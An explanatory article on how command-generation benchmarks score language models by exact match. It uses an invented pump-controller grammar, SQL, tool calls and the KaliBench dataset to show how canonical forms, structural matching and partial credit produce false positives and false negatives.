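# Exact-match scoring of commands generated by language models: how the benchmarks work and what the metric misses

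## Command grammars and the step from matching to correctness

Exact match is a way of scoring commands written by a language model. For example, a technician types "Run pump 2 at 5 ml/min for ten minutes", and the model outputs `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min --duration 10`. A program compares this output with a reference command that the makers of the test wrote beforehand as the correct answer. The model scores 1 for that request if the two are equal under a stated comparison, and 0 otherwise. Researchers grade shell commands, database queries, tool calls and robot instructions this way.

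Exact-match scoring is attractive because nobody has to run the model's commands. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,504 pairs of requests and commands for the security tools of Kali Linux. It scores models only by comparing their commands with the reference commands, which takes little enough computation for the scores to be used as a training signal. When the models saw only the request, no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) matched more than 42% of the reference commands exactly. A command that doesn't match may still be right, so concluding that it is wrong requires further premises, and stating those premises requires some grammar.

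### A grammar for a pump

A command grammar is the set of formal rules that determine which strings are valid commands in a given notation. It has two kinds of ingredient. Terminals are pieces of text that appear in the command as they stand, such as `pump` or `--rate`. Rules give a name to a pattern and list what may replace that name, as llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* explains for the grammars that its users write to restrict a model's output. Here is a complete grammar for the technician's pump controller, which is invented:

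```
command   ::= "pump" pump-no settings
settings  ::= rate | rate duration | duration rate
rate      ::= ("--rate" | "-r") number [unit]
duration  ::= ("--duration" | "-d") number
pump-no   ::= "1" | "2" | "3" | "4"
unit      ::= "ml/min" | "l/h"
number    ::= digit+ ["." digit+]
digit     ::= "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

The sign `::=` means "can become". Quotation marks enclose terminals, a vertical bar separates alternatives, square brackets enclose an optional part, and a plus sign means "one or more". Spaces separate the items, except inside a number. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, uses the same brackets and bars to describe the arguments of command-line programs (The Open Group, 2013).

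Every valid pump command therefore has a pump number and a rate. The unit and duration are optional. The rate and duration may come in either order, and each has two interchangeable flag names, or aliases, one long and one short.

The pump's manual, not the grammar, defines what a command does. Suppose the manual has three entries: a rate without a unit is in ml/min, a duration is in minutes, and a pump started without a duration runs until someone stops it. The default unit has to come from the manual because the grammar only makes the unit optional.

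Parsing a command means finding the rules that produce it. In `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min --duration 10`, the word `pump` and the pump number 2 match the start of the `command` rule. The rest must match `settings`. It starts with `--rate`, which rules out the alternative that begins with a duration. The `rate` rule matches `--rate`, the number 5 and the optional unit `ml/min`, and the `duration` rule matches the remaining `--duration 10`. Nothing is left over, so the command is valid, and the parser has identified its parts: pump 2, rate 5, unit ml/min, duration 10. The parser rejects `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min for 10` when it reaches `for`, because no rule allows that word.

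Even this small grammar gives the technician's command sixteen spellings: two names for each flag, two orders, and the unit either present or absent (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Writing 5.0 for 5 adds more. Real notations are looser. SCPI, a command language for laboratory instruments, closely resembles the pump grammar. *Introducing SCPI Commands*, from Rohde & Schwarz, uses capital letters to mark the part of a keyword that the user must type, so `TRIG1:LEV2 3.5` and `TRIGGER1:LEVEL2 3.5` are the same command, but `TRIGGE1:LEVE2 3.5` is invalid. On GNU systems, a user may shorten a long flag to any unambiguous beginning, according to GNU C Library's *Argument Syntax*. Under that convention, `--dur 10` would mean the same as `--duration 10`.

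### Parsing, doing what the user asked, and matching

Parsing, doing what the user asked, and equaling the reference are three different properties of a generated command. People often treat one as a substitute for another, but a few answers to the technician's request show how they differ. The reference is `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min --duration 10`, and "equal" here means identical text. The next section covers looser comparisons.

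| Generated command | Parses | Does what the technician asked | Equals the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min --duration 10` | yes | yes | yes |
| `pump 2 -d 10 -r 5` | yes | yes | no |
| `pump 2 --rate 5 l/h --duration 10` | yes | no | no |
| `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min for 10` | no | no | no |

The command with `l/h` is flawless as a piece of notation and runs the pump almost seventeen times too fast.

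This gap between parsing and correctness is large in practice. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks in 18 specialised languages, from circuit descriptions to molecule notation. They checked each output's syntax and tested whether it did the task. On average, 31.37% of outputs passed the syntax check and 11.64% passed the task test. The study left out the strongest commercial models, so these rates are a poor guide to what the best systems can do. The roughly threefold ratio between the rates is more interesting, but it varied widely between languages. In two languages nearly every output failed the syntax check, while in others a fair share passed it but almost none did the task.

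Grammar-constrained decoding gives a cleaner test because it eliminates syntax errors. A model writes its output in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step the method blocks any token the grammar does not allow. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) built a version that guarantees valid output and tested it on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every output parsed, but only 51 to 63% of the database queries returned the expected result, and only 22 to 32% of the formulas for planning drone flights were logically equivalent to the reference.

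Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026), in *Projectional Decoding*, report results with and without an enforced grammar for short programs that answer questions about a scene. Without the grammar, their smallest model wrote valid programs 9% of the time and gave the right answer 2% of the time. With it, validity rose to 100% and accuracy to 28%. For the middle-sized model, validity rose from 88% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 39% to 37%. Enforcing a grammar therefore helps a model that cannot write the notation, but does little for one that mostly can and may even make it less accurate. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes how a constraint can leave a model choosing among low-probability tokens, where it easily picks one that leads to a valid but incorrect output.

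A correct command can also fail to match the reference, as `pump 2 -d 10 -r 5` shows. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, in which both `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` answer a request to print the disk usage of the current directory. The two commands share little beyond the program name, and even their output differs, because the second gives the size in a more readable unit.

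The gap between exact-match scores and the share of queries that return the right result varies. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of models that write queries about the structure of program code, 26.7% of one model's queries were identical to the reference and 43.3% returned the same result. *text2ql* (2026) reports 0% exact match for a rule-based query generator whose queries all returned the right result. A query that returns the same result as the reference may still be wrong. *Seq2SQL* (2017), an early paper on turning questions into database queries, gives the example of a query that counts the names attached to an identity number when the question calls for counting the numbers. The two counts agree as long as no two people with different names share a number.

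### Benchmarks and the errors of a metric

A command benchmark consists of requests, a reference command for each request, and a comparison rule. Write *x* for a request, *r* for its reference and *y* for the command that the model generates. The comparison rule is a function *c*(*y*, *r*) with the value 1 or 0, and the model's score is the average of that value over all requests. For exact match the function has a simple form:

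*c*(*y*, *r*) = 1 if *C*(*y*) = *C*(*r*), and 0 otherwise.

Here *C* is a procedure that rewrites a command into its canonical form, one agreed way of writing all commands that differ only in notation. (Rohde & Schwarz use "canonical form" differently, for the template with the capital letters.) If *C* leaves every string unchanged, exact match compares plain text. For the pump, *C* might write every flag in full, put the rate before the duration and always add the unit, which would reduce the sixteen spellings to one. *OptiSQL* (2026) uses a cautious *C* for database queries that standardizes spacing, punctuation and the case of keywords, and puts simple lists of conditions in a fixed order.

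The request *x* is not an input to *c*(*y*, *r*), so under exact match the reference must represent everything the user wanted. Westenfelder and colleagues also define a benchmark as test data plus a function that judges equivalence, but their ideal function takes the request as an input along with the results of the two commands.

A metric of this kind can make two errors. A false negative is a correct command that it marks wrong, and a false positive is a wrong command that it marks correct. Two ratios summarise them. With TP for the number of correct commands that the metric accepts, FP for the false positives and FN for the false negatives,

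precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of accepted commands that are correct, and recall is the share of correct commands that the metric accepts. Measuring either requires a better way to tell which commands are correct, and any error in that standard carries over into the estimate. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses human annotators as the standard, while *SWE-Cycle* (2026), which concerns programming agents, measures the errors of its model-based evaluator against a test script.

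The figures from *NegT2IBench* concern images, but they show how to measure an automatic evaluator against human annotators. Annotators accepted 206 of 600 images and the evaluator accepted 221, with 46 false positives and 31 false negatives. Both accepted 175 images, so the evaluator's precision is 175/221, or 79%, and its recall is 175/206, or 85%. The overall acceptance rates, 34.3% and 36.8%, are close even though the evaluator misjudged 77 images, because false positives and false negatives offset each other in the total. Another evaluator in the same comparison wrongly rejected 170 of the 206 good images, a recall of 17%, so it would give even a good generator a low score. Comparing commands as plain text carries the same risk of rejecting correct outputs.

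### The premises behind exact match

Anyone who reads a match score as the share of correct commands makes two inferences, from "matches" to "correct" and from "does not match" to "wrong". They rest on these premises:

- The reference is right.
- The request has one right answer, apart from notation.
- The comparison removes all differences of notation and no others.

Suppose first that a command matches the reference. If the comparison ignores only differences in notation, the two are the same command, even if they are written differently, so if the reference is correct, the command is too. This inference does not assume that there is only one correct answer.

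Inferring that a command is wrong because it does not match the reference takes more assumptions than inferring that a matching command is right. The first inference is valid if the reference is right, the request has only one right answer apart from notation, and the comparison removes every difference in notation. A right command could then differ from the reference only in notation, so the two would match.

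Each premise can fail separately. If the benchmark mistakenly stores `pump 2 --rate 5 l/h --duration 10` for the technician's request, every correct answer becomes a false negative, and any model that makes the same mistake gets a false positive. Exact match is guaranteed perfect precision only if every stored command is correct, and a stricter comparison can't correct a wrong one.

Matching produces false negatives when a request has several correct answers. For example, a command can fulfil "Deliver 50 ml with pump 2" by running the pump at 5 ml/min for ten minutes or at 10 ml/min for five. Both commands are correct, but they are not semantically equivalent, which would mean having the same effect in every situation, because one finishes sooner. The `du` commands are a real example of this problem. A more sophisticated canonical form would not solve it either. A rule that treated commands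 as equal whenever they deliver equal volumes would score this request correctly, but it would produce false positives for the technician, who asked for a particular rate.

A comparison can also ignore too few differences or too many. If it does not treat `-r` and `--rate` as the same flag, correct commands fail. If it ignores word order entirely, `pump 2 --rate 10 ml/min --duration 5` is a false positive, because it contains the same words as the technician's command. Which differences are safe to ignore depends on the notation. Under The Open Group's guidelines, the order of options should not matter unless the documentation lets a later option override an earlier one, but the order of operands, such as file names, may matter. Li and colleagues likewise allow flags in any order but keep positional arguments in a fixed order.

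General knowledge is a poor guide to such details. Engineers normally read mV as millivolts and MV as megavolts, but the instrument in Keysight's *Introduction to the SCPI Language* ignores case and treats both as millivolts, yet it treats "mhz" as megahertz. Sometimes the notation doesn't settle whether two commands are equivalent. A rate of 0.3 l/h equals 5 ml/min, so a comparison that converts units would match them. But a controller that rounds litres per hour to whole numbers would round 0.3 to zero, and the pump would not start.

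## Degrees of exact match, from identical text to identical structure

Benchmarks that report "exact match" often compare commands differently, because each has its own procedure *C* for rewriting commands before the comparison. One benchmark's *C* may change nothing, while another's may expand aliases, reorder flags and convert units, so the same output can score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

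### Five rules for one pump

A request with more than one right answer shows the whole range. For "Deliver 50 ml with pump 2", let the reference *r* be `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min --duration 10`, and suppose that the controller ignores case and does not round. From strictest to loosest, a benchmark could require the generated command *y* to have:

- the same bytes as the reference: *y* = *r*
- the same cleaned text: *N*(*y*) = *N*(*r*)
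- the same canonical form: *K*(*N*(*y*)) = *K*(*N*(*r*))
- the same parsed parts: *P*(*K*(*N*(*y*))) = *P*(*K*(*N*(*r*)))
- the same parsed parts as at least one command on a list of right answers

*N* turns capitals into small letters and runs of spaces into single spaces. *K* then puts the cleaned command into canonical form:

1. Parse the command, and give it a score of 0 if it is invalid.
2. Replace `-r` with `--rate` and `-d` with `--duration`.
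3. Put the rate before the duration.
4. Add `ml/min` if the rate has no unit, and convert a rate in l/h to ml/min.

These steps turn `pump 2 -d 10 -r 5` first into `pump 2 --duration 10 --rate 5`, then into `pump 2 --rate 5 --duration 10`, and finally into the reference command.

The result of *K* is still text, in which 5 and 5.0 differ. *P* splits that text into typed parts (pump 2, rate 5, duration 10) and stores the rate and duration as numbers, so 5.0 equals 5. A structural match compares these parts. The benchmark's list of right answers also includes `pump 2 --rate 10 ml/min --duration 5`, which delivers the same 50 ml.

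| Generated command | Bytes | Cleaned text | Canonical form | Parsed parts | Any listed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min --duration 10` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `PUMP 2 --rate 5 ML/MIN --duration 10` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `pump 2 -d 10 -r 5` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `pump 2 --rate 0.3 l/h --duration 10` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `pump 2 --rate 5.0 ml/min --duration 10` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
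| `pump 2 --rate 10 ml/min --duration 5` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `pump 2 --rate 5 ml/min --duration 5` (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rule rejects the wrong command, which delivers only 25 ml. Metric recall rises from one in six for identical bytes to six in six for the list. Loosening the rule cannot lower a score in this series, because two commands that already match will still match after both are rewritten in the same way.

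But the pump is an easy case. In a Unix shell, even ignoring case is unsafe, because `ls -r` lists files in reverse order and `ls -R` also lists the contents of subfolders. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models on 309 tasks, using a rule that lowercases all values and strips punctuation. If the rule counts the decimal point as punctuation, it treats 1.5 and 15 as a match.

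Real benchmarks also rarely follow this order from strict to loose. KaliBench's parser handles flag aliases, but other structural matches don't account for aliases or default values, so they can be stricter than a good canonical form in one respect and looser in another, as the best-known structural match for database queries is.

### Spider's exact set match

A query in SQL, the standard language for database queries, consists of clauses. `SELECT` names the columns to return, `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` gives the conditions a row must meet. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced 10,181 questions about 200 databases, with reference SQL queries and a comparison that became known as exact set match.

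The comparison splits the generated and reference queries into components, such as the `SELECT` clause, the `WHERE` clause and the keywords, and turns each component into a set. For example, `SELECT avg(col1), max(col2), min(col1)` becomes a set with two members, (avg, min, col1) and (max, col2). Sets have no order, so listing the same expressions in a different order gives the same set. The generated query scores 1 if all its components match those of the reference, and 0 otherwise.

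The sets leave out literal values. One of Spider's questions asks for the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders, and its reference is:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4
```

Now suppose a model writes `cylinders > 8`. Both `SELECT` clauses count rows, and both `WHERE` clauses compare `cylinders` using "greater than". Every component matches, so the query scores 1 even though it counts the wrong cars.

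Yu and colleagues deliberately left values out of the comparison. The best model they tested matched only 12.4% of the references when the databases were new to it, and they considered the structure of a query a more urgent problem than its values. They also argued that users usually know which values they want and need help with the SQL. That was reasonable in 2018 but is much harder to defend for current language models, which can fill in values. *DB-GPT-Hub* (2024), a benchmark suite for language models that write SQL, still defines exact set match as a comparison that ignores values.

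Spider's scoring program does have an option to check values, but turning it on doesn't fix everything. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, examined queries that passed exact set match but returned a different result from the reference. They found several more differences that the program ignores:

- The condition of a `JOIN`, which determines how rows from two tables go together. Linking dogs to breeds by the breed's code matches linking them by the breed's name.
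- `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicate rows, except inside functions such as `COUNT`.
- The number after `LIMIT`, which sets how many rows to return. A query for the latest two dates matches a query for the latest one.

The same comparison also rejects correct queries. A query can find the heaviest dog's weight with `MAX(weight)` or by sorting the dogs by weight and returning the top row, but these two queries share few components. The program's grammar is also limited. It doesn't support a list of values such as `IN (1, 2, 3)`, and it allows only one subquery. On BIRD, a benchmark with more complex queries, the program often crashed and counted the query as wrong. Mostly because of these parser problems, five systems scored only 5.7% to 9.1% on BIRD under exact set match, although 37% to 52% of their queries returned the right result.

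Ascoli and colleagues' fix is a metric called Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM). It parses each query into a syntax tree, a diagram of the query's parts and how they nest, then simplifies both trees with rewriting rules and compares them. Some rules remove differences in notation, such as letter case and column order. Another 26 cover deeper equivalences, and 16 of those apply only under a stated condition, usually one that the database's schema (the description of its tables, columns and constraints) must meet.

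For example, `COUNT(*)` counts all rows, while `COUNT(dog_id)` counts only rows in which `dog_id` has a value. ETM treats the two queries as equal only if the schema forbids empty entries in that column, because the counts must then agree. The canonical form therefore depends on the schema as well as the query.

ETM's published error rates are much lower than those of exact set match. On BIRD, false negatives fell from 21–29% under exact set match to under 3% under ETM. On Spider, false positives fell from 3–6% to 0.1% or less. These figures probably overstate ETM's accuracy, because Ascoli and colleagues derived its rules from errors on the same two benchmarks, and a new model may favour equivalent forms that no rule covers.

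At least one of the rules is also too generous. It treats the following queries as equal under any schema:

```
SELECT * FROM dogs WHERE name IN
    (SELECT name FROM dogs WHERE age < 10)

SELECT * FROM dogs WHERE age < 10
```

If a two-year-old dog and a twelve-year-old dog are both called Rex, the query with the inner `SELECT` returns both, and the simpler one returns only the younger dog, so the rule holds only if names are unique. Mistakes like this are easy to make when writing a canonical form by hand, and each one adds false positives.

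### Matching the syntax tree of a function call

Software agents act by calling functions, or "tools", which are programs the model can invoke by name with a set of arguments, such as `place_order(order_type="Buy", symbol="OMEG", price=457.23, amount=150)`. These calls have a simpler grammar than SQL, so matching their structure should be easier.

The most widely used test is the leaderboard that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, introduced. It parses each call into a syntax tree and compares the tree with a reference, which lets it cover thousands of functions without running them. (For conversations of several turns, BFCL runs the calls in simulated environments instead.)

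*UniACE* (2026) restates the matching rules as instructions for a model judge, and Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning through Exploration*, restate them for use in training. In outline, the check works like this:

1. Parse the output, and reject it if the number of calls differs from the reference.
2. Compare the function names, which must be identical.
3. Reject a call that lacks a required argument or adds one that the reference does not have. The order of named arguments does not matter.
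4. Compare each value according to its type. True must match true, and a list must contain the same items in the same order.
5. If the request needs several calls, accept the output only if all of them pass.

The reference can list several accepted values for one argument. This helps when a city can be written as "New York" or "NYC", but it works badly when the right value of one argument depends on another. Suppose the pump were a function, `run_pump(pump, rate, duration)`, and the request were again to deliver 50 ml. A rate of 5 with a duration of 10 is correct, and so is a rate of 10 with a duration of 5. If the reference lists the accepted rates and durations separately, `run_pump(2, 5, 5)` also passes, although it delivers 25 ml. Listing complete calls, as the loosest rule in the pump table does, avoids this problem.

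*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) goes further by exempting some arguments from strict comparison. These are arguments that have no single right answer, such as free text, or that depend on the result of an earlier call. The reference contains a placeholder for each one. This prevents false negatives but leaves those arguments largely untested.

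A checker that works on one benchmark can fail badly on another. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) needed to know which of several models would get a tool call right, so they tried BFCL's checker on five collections of calls. They then wrote a more tolerant checker and used both to score the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat.

| Collection | Entries | Accepted by BFCL's checker | Accepted by the revised checker |
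|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (single-turn tasks) | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% |

The choice of checker hardly affects scores on BFCL's own tasks, but on ConFETTI the model scores zero with one checker and gets more than half the calls right with another. A score of exactly zero from a capable model is a reason to suspect the scoring program.

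Agarwal and colleagues traced the rejections to five causes, most of which are differences that a canonical form should remove. BFCL's checker compared lists item by item even when their order had no meaning. It treated every argument in the reference as required, so a model failed if it left out an argument whose default value was already correct. Small differences in strings and timestamps caused mismatches. An argument that contained a nested object stopped the check. A list of lists in the reference was ambiguous. For example, `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` could mean that either `[1, 2]` or `[3, 4]` is acceptable, or that the right value is the whole table of numbers. The revised checker resolves this by looking up the argument's type in the tool's description.

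Accounts of how BFCL compares strings conflict. Agarwal and colleagues list differences in case and punctuation among the causes of false rejections, while Patel and colleagues say BFCL already ignores both. Agarwal's team used version 3 of the benchmark and Patel's used version 4, which may explain the difference. Either way, a benchmark's name doesn't fully specify the matching rule used to compute a score.

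Agarwal and colleagues tested the revised checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a model judge, but they don't report its error rate against human labels. The checker also accepts some strings that don't match exactly. If two strings of several words still differ after cleaning, a small language model turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the checker accepts the pair if the similarity is at least 0.85. This helps with rephrased messages, but it may also accept "Terminal 1" in place of "Terminal 2".

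### Pairing calls and allowing several routes

When a request needs several calls, a scorer has to decide which generated call to compare with which reference call. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, an evaluation library that handles this pairing as a separate problem. The paper reports that BFCL and two other tools pair calls greedily, giving each call the first partner that fits and never revisiting the choice.

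A greedy scorer can reject a correct answer. Suppose a user asks for two pumps to run at 5 ml/min, one of which must be pump 2. The reference has one call that requires only `rate=5` and another that requires `pump=2` and `rate=5`. The model correctly starts pumps 2 and 3 at that rate. The scorer may match the model's call for pump 2 to the reference call that accepts any pump. The remaining reference call requires pump 2, but only the call for pump 3 is left, so the scorer finds one match instead of two.

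AuditKIT uses maximum bipartite matching. It draws a link between a generated call and a reference call whenever they are compatible, then chooses as many links as possible without using any call twice. If a call has no free partner, the algorithm looks for a chain of reassignments that would free one. Here it moves pump 2 to the reference call that requires it and gives pump 3 to the other. With |*M*| for the number of matched pairs,

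precision = |*M*| / (number of generated calls)  and  recall = |*M*| / (number of reference calls).

Both rise from 1/2 under greedy pairing to 1.

The library's user decides what "compatible" means. In exact mode, all arguments must be equal. In subset mode, the generated call must contain every argument in the reference but may add others. In name mode, only the function's name must match. The pump example needs subset mode because one reference call does not specify which pump to start, but subset mode would also accept two calls that both start pump 2. The matching algorithm cannot fix this because each pair of calls is compatible, and neither reference call includes the requirement that the pumps differ.

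A reference in AuditKIT can also contain several permitted routes, each a complete sequence of calls. For the 50 ml request, one route would have the call with a rate of 5 and a duration of 10, and another would have it with a rate of 10 and a duration of 5. AuditKIT computes all its scores against the route that best fits the output, so under exact mode an output can't pass by combining the rate from one route with the duration from another. Arora and colleagues call these scores optimistic because the program chooses the route after it has the model's output. Adding a route can raise the score for matched calls but never lower it.

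AuditKIT scores the grouping of calls separately from the calls themselves. If calls *a* and *b* are independent and *c* needs their results, the reference puts *a* and *b* together in one turn and *c* in the next. A model that makes all three calls at once gets full marks for the individual calls, even though it made *c* before its inputs existed, but its precision score for parallel calls falls to 0. A model that makes the calls one at a time loses marks on recall for parallel calls, though it may well have done the job correctly, only more slowly. Arora and colleagues therefore treat these scores as measures of agreement with the reference, not of success at the task.

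### Similarity and partial credit

Precision and recall over calls already depart from exact match, because an output can score between 0 and 1. Similarity scores depart from it further. BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words an output shares with a reference:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and *B* is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference.

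The technician's original request was to run pump 2 at 5 ml/min for ten minutes. The wrong command `pump 2 --rate 5 l/h --duration 10` shares six of its seven words with the reference, as well as four of its six word pairs, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The two commands are the same length, so *B* is 1, and BLEU is (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4), or about 0.49. The correct command `pump 2 -d 10 -r 5` shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0.

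Agarwal and colleagues considered BLEU for scoring tool calls and rejected it. BLEU can rank a wrong command above the right one, so it is useless for judging whether a command is correct. It makes more sense for translation, where a sentence with one unusual word may still be decent.

Partial credit for the parsed parts is more sensible. Let *A* be the set of parts in the generated command and *R* the set in the reference, each with its value. Then

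F1 = 2|*A* ∩ *R*| / (|*A*| + |*R*|)  and  Jaccard overlap = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A* ∪ *R*|.

The `l/h` command has four parts: pump 2, rate 5, unit l/h and duration 10. Three of them match the reference, so its F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. The two commands have five distinct parts between them, so the Jaccard overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. For a single command the choice of formula hardly matters, since Jaccard overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1) and both rank any two commands the same way. The correct command with short flags scores 1 on both once a parser has expanded the aliases and added the default unit.

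But 0.75 is a strange score for a command that runs a pump almost seventeen times too fast. F1 gives every part of a command the same weight, however serious an error in that part would be. In the stock order above, replacing "Buy" with "Sell" also leaves three of the four arguments correct.

Partial credit shows where a model goes wrong better than exact match does. Yu and colleagues reported F1 for each component of a query as well as exact match. On unfamiliar databases, their best model had an exact-match score of 12.4%. Its F1 was 64% for keywords and 44.5% for `SELECT` clauses but only 19.8% for `WHERE` clauses, which showed that conditions were the main difficulty.

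*Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) similarly scores the choice of function, the argument names and the argument values separately. The value score counts only arguments that the model named correctly. A model that supplies only one of three arguments, with the correct value, therefore gets 100% for values, so the value score means little without the name score.

Hao and colleagues instead trained their model with a reward of 1 if both the format and the whole answer were right, and 0 otherwise. They argue that complicated rewards often work poorly for models that can already use tools. A model that rarely produces a complete correct call would learn little from a 0/1 reward.

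### When order carries meaning

Most of the tolerant rules above ignore some kind of order. That is safe for the pump's flags, because each one identifies the value that follows it. Unix's copy command has no such labels for its file names:

```
cp report.txt backup.txt
cp backup.txt report.txt
```

A copy command with `report.txt` as the source and `backup.txt` as the destination updates the backup. Reversing the names overwrites the report with the old copy. A rule that compares arguments as a set gives both commands the same score. Models make this kind of mistake. Hao and colleagues illustrate their method with a case where a model trained by an older method swaps the arguments of a call.

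The revised checker of Agarwal and colleagues carries a similar risk. It ignores order when comparing simple lists, which is fine for the recipients of a message but would let a swapped latitude and longitude pass. Their comparison of the two checkers can't show how often this causes a false positive, because it assumes the revised checker's results are correct. For one collection, in which calls change files or other stored data and so depend on earlier calls, they did switch to a version that checks the order of calls.

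A benchmark can set the matching rule separately for each argument instead of applying one strict or loose rule to all of them. The tool's description often includes, or could include, the necessary information, such as whether a list is ordered, what the default is, and which units are interchangeable. Naming the arguments also helps. In `copy(source="report.txt", destination="backup.txt")`, the arguments can appear in either order, but swapping the files changes both values, so even a rule that ignores argument order rejects the swap.

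## How a command benchmark is built

Most of the work in building a command benchmark goes into the requests and reference commands rather than the comparison. KaliBench is a good example because Li and colleagues published their prompts, filters and scoring formulas. Kali Linux is a version of Linux for security testing, and its documentation covers 2,372 command-line tools. Some are everyday programs, such as Git, which tracks versions of files, and dos2unix, which converts line endings in text files. The finished benchmark covers 1,642 of these tools.

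### Writing requests from a manual

Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max, a large language model from Alibaba, the manual for one tool at a time. For each tool, the model wrote 10 to 13 requests and a command for each request, which produced about 27,700 pairs in total. The model also split every command into the tool's name, its flags (with their values and aliases) and its positional arguments, which are values without a flag, such as file names.

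Exact match requires each request to have only one valid command, so Qwen3-Max was instructed to spell out every value, avoid vague words such as "quick" and "default", and check that no other command would fit. It also had to write its commands in a canonical form: the tool's name, long flags, short flags in alphabetical order, flags with values, and finally the positional arguments in the order given in the manual.

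This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the model had only one manual at a time and could look for alternatives within a tool but not for other tools that do the same job. For example, `sha256sum report.txt` and `openssl dgst -sha256 report.txt` compute the same digital fingerprint of a file. A request for that fingerprint has at least two right answers on any computer with both programs, unless it names the one to use.

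### From 27,700 pairs to 8,504

An early manual inspection showed that more than half of the generated commands contained invented or misspelled flags, such as `--silent` where the tool has `--silence`. Li and colleagues therefore put the pairs through four filters. They report the shares removed by the first three, and the approximate figures in this table are calculated from those shares.

| Step | Main target | Share removed | Pairs left |
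|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | | | 27,700 |
| Model check, with regeneration | Undocumented flags, commands that don't fit the request | 47.65% | 14,500 |
| Sandbox run | Tools and options that don't exist | 11.95% | about 12,800 |
| Human review | Wrong references, ambiguous requests | 4.9% | about 12,100 |
| Deduplication | Near-copies | about 30% | 8,504 |

For the model check, a language model read the request, the command and the manual, then judged whether the manual listed every flag in the command and whether the command could reasonably do what the user wanted. It did not look for other commands that would do the same thing. The first round rejected 53.8% of the pairs and left 413 tools with no pairs, so the researchers generated and checked new ones, which brought the total back to 14,500.

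Next, they ran each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of Kali Linux, with a time limit of 20 seconds. They rejected a command if the system could not find the tool or the tool did not recognise an option. They kept commands that failed for other reasons, because the file names and addresses in the requests were made up, so a correct command could easily fail for lack of a file. The run therefore tests little more than whether a tool accepts the command's syntax.

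One mistake that passed both filters involved `dos2unix -n`, which takes an input file followed by an output file. The request was to convert `mac.txt` to `unix3.txt`, but the reference command reversed the names. If neither file exists, both versions fail, so running them doesn't show which one is right.

The human review began with requests that even the strongest model got wrong when given the manual, because the reference command itself might be wrong. An AI agent gave a first verdict on each case, and the researchers made the final decision. They found that 4.9% of the remaining pairs were invalid. In one, the user wanted a completion script for the bash shell, which requires `kustomize completion bash`, but the reference left out `bash`.

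This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses any wrong reference that the strongest model reproduces, because nobody checks a pair when the model's output matches the reference. The 4.9% is therefore not an error rate for the whole dataset. Removing the invalid pairs also automatically raises the strongest model's score, because it had failed every one of them.

Deduplication then removed about 3,600 pairs, more than the sandbox run and the human review combined. A program grouped pairs whose similarity in meaning exceeded 0.90 (identical pairs score 1) and kept representatives from each group.

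By the end, 730 of the original 2,372 tools had no pairs left. These tools probably aren't a random selection, because a tool with a confusing manual is more likely to lose all its pairs. The benchmark may therefore be somewhat easier than one that covered all the tools.

Li and colleagues used 5,000 pairs as the test set and kept the other 3,504 for training models. The test set covers all 1,642 tools, with about three requests for each.

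### Parsing and scoring an answer

A program extracts the model's command and splits it into words with shlex, a Python library that follows the rules of a Unix shell, so a quoted file name stays in one piece even if it contains a space. The program then sorts the words into the tool's name, flags and positional arguments. It needs a list of the flags that take values to determine whether `notes.tar` in `tar -f notes.tar` belongs to `-f` or is a separate argument.

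There are five scores:

- **Tool accuracy** is 1 if the tool's name is right and 0 otherwise.
- **Flag F1** compares the names of the flags, treating aliases as equal. It ignores their values.
- **Positional F1** compares the positional arguments, which must be identical but may be in any order.
- **Total score** is the average of these three.
- **Exact correctness** is 1 only if the tool and all arguments match the reference.

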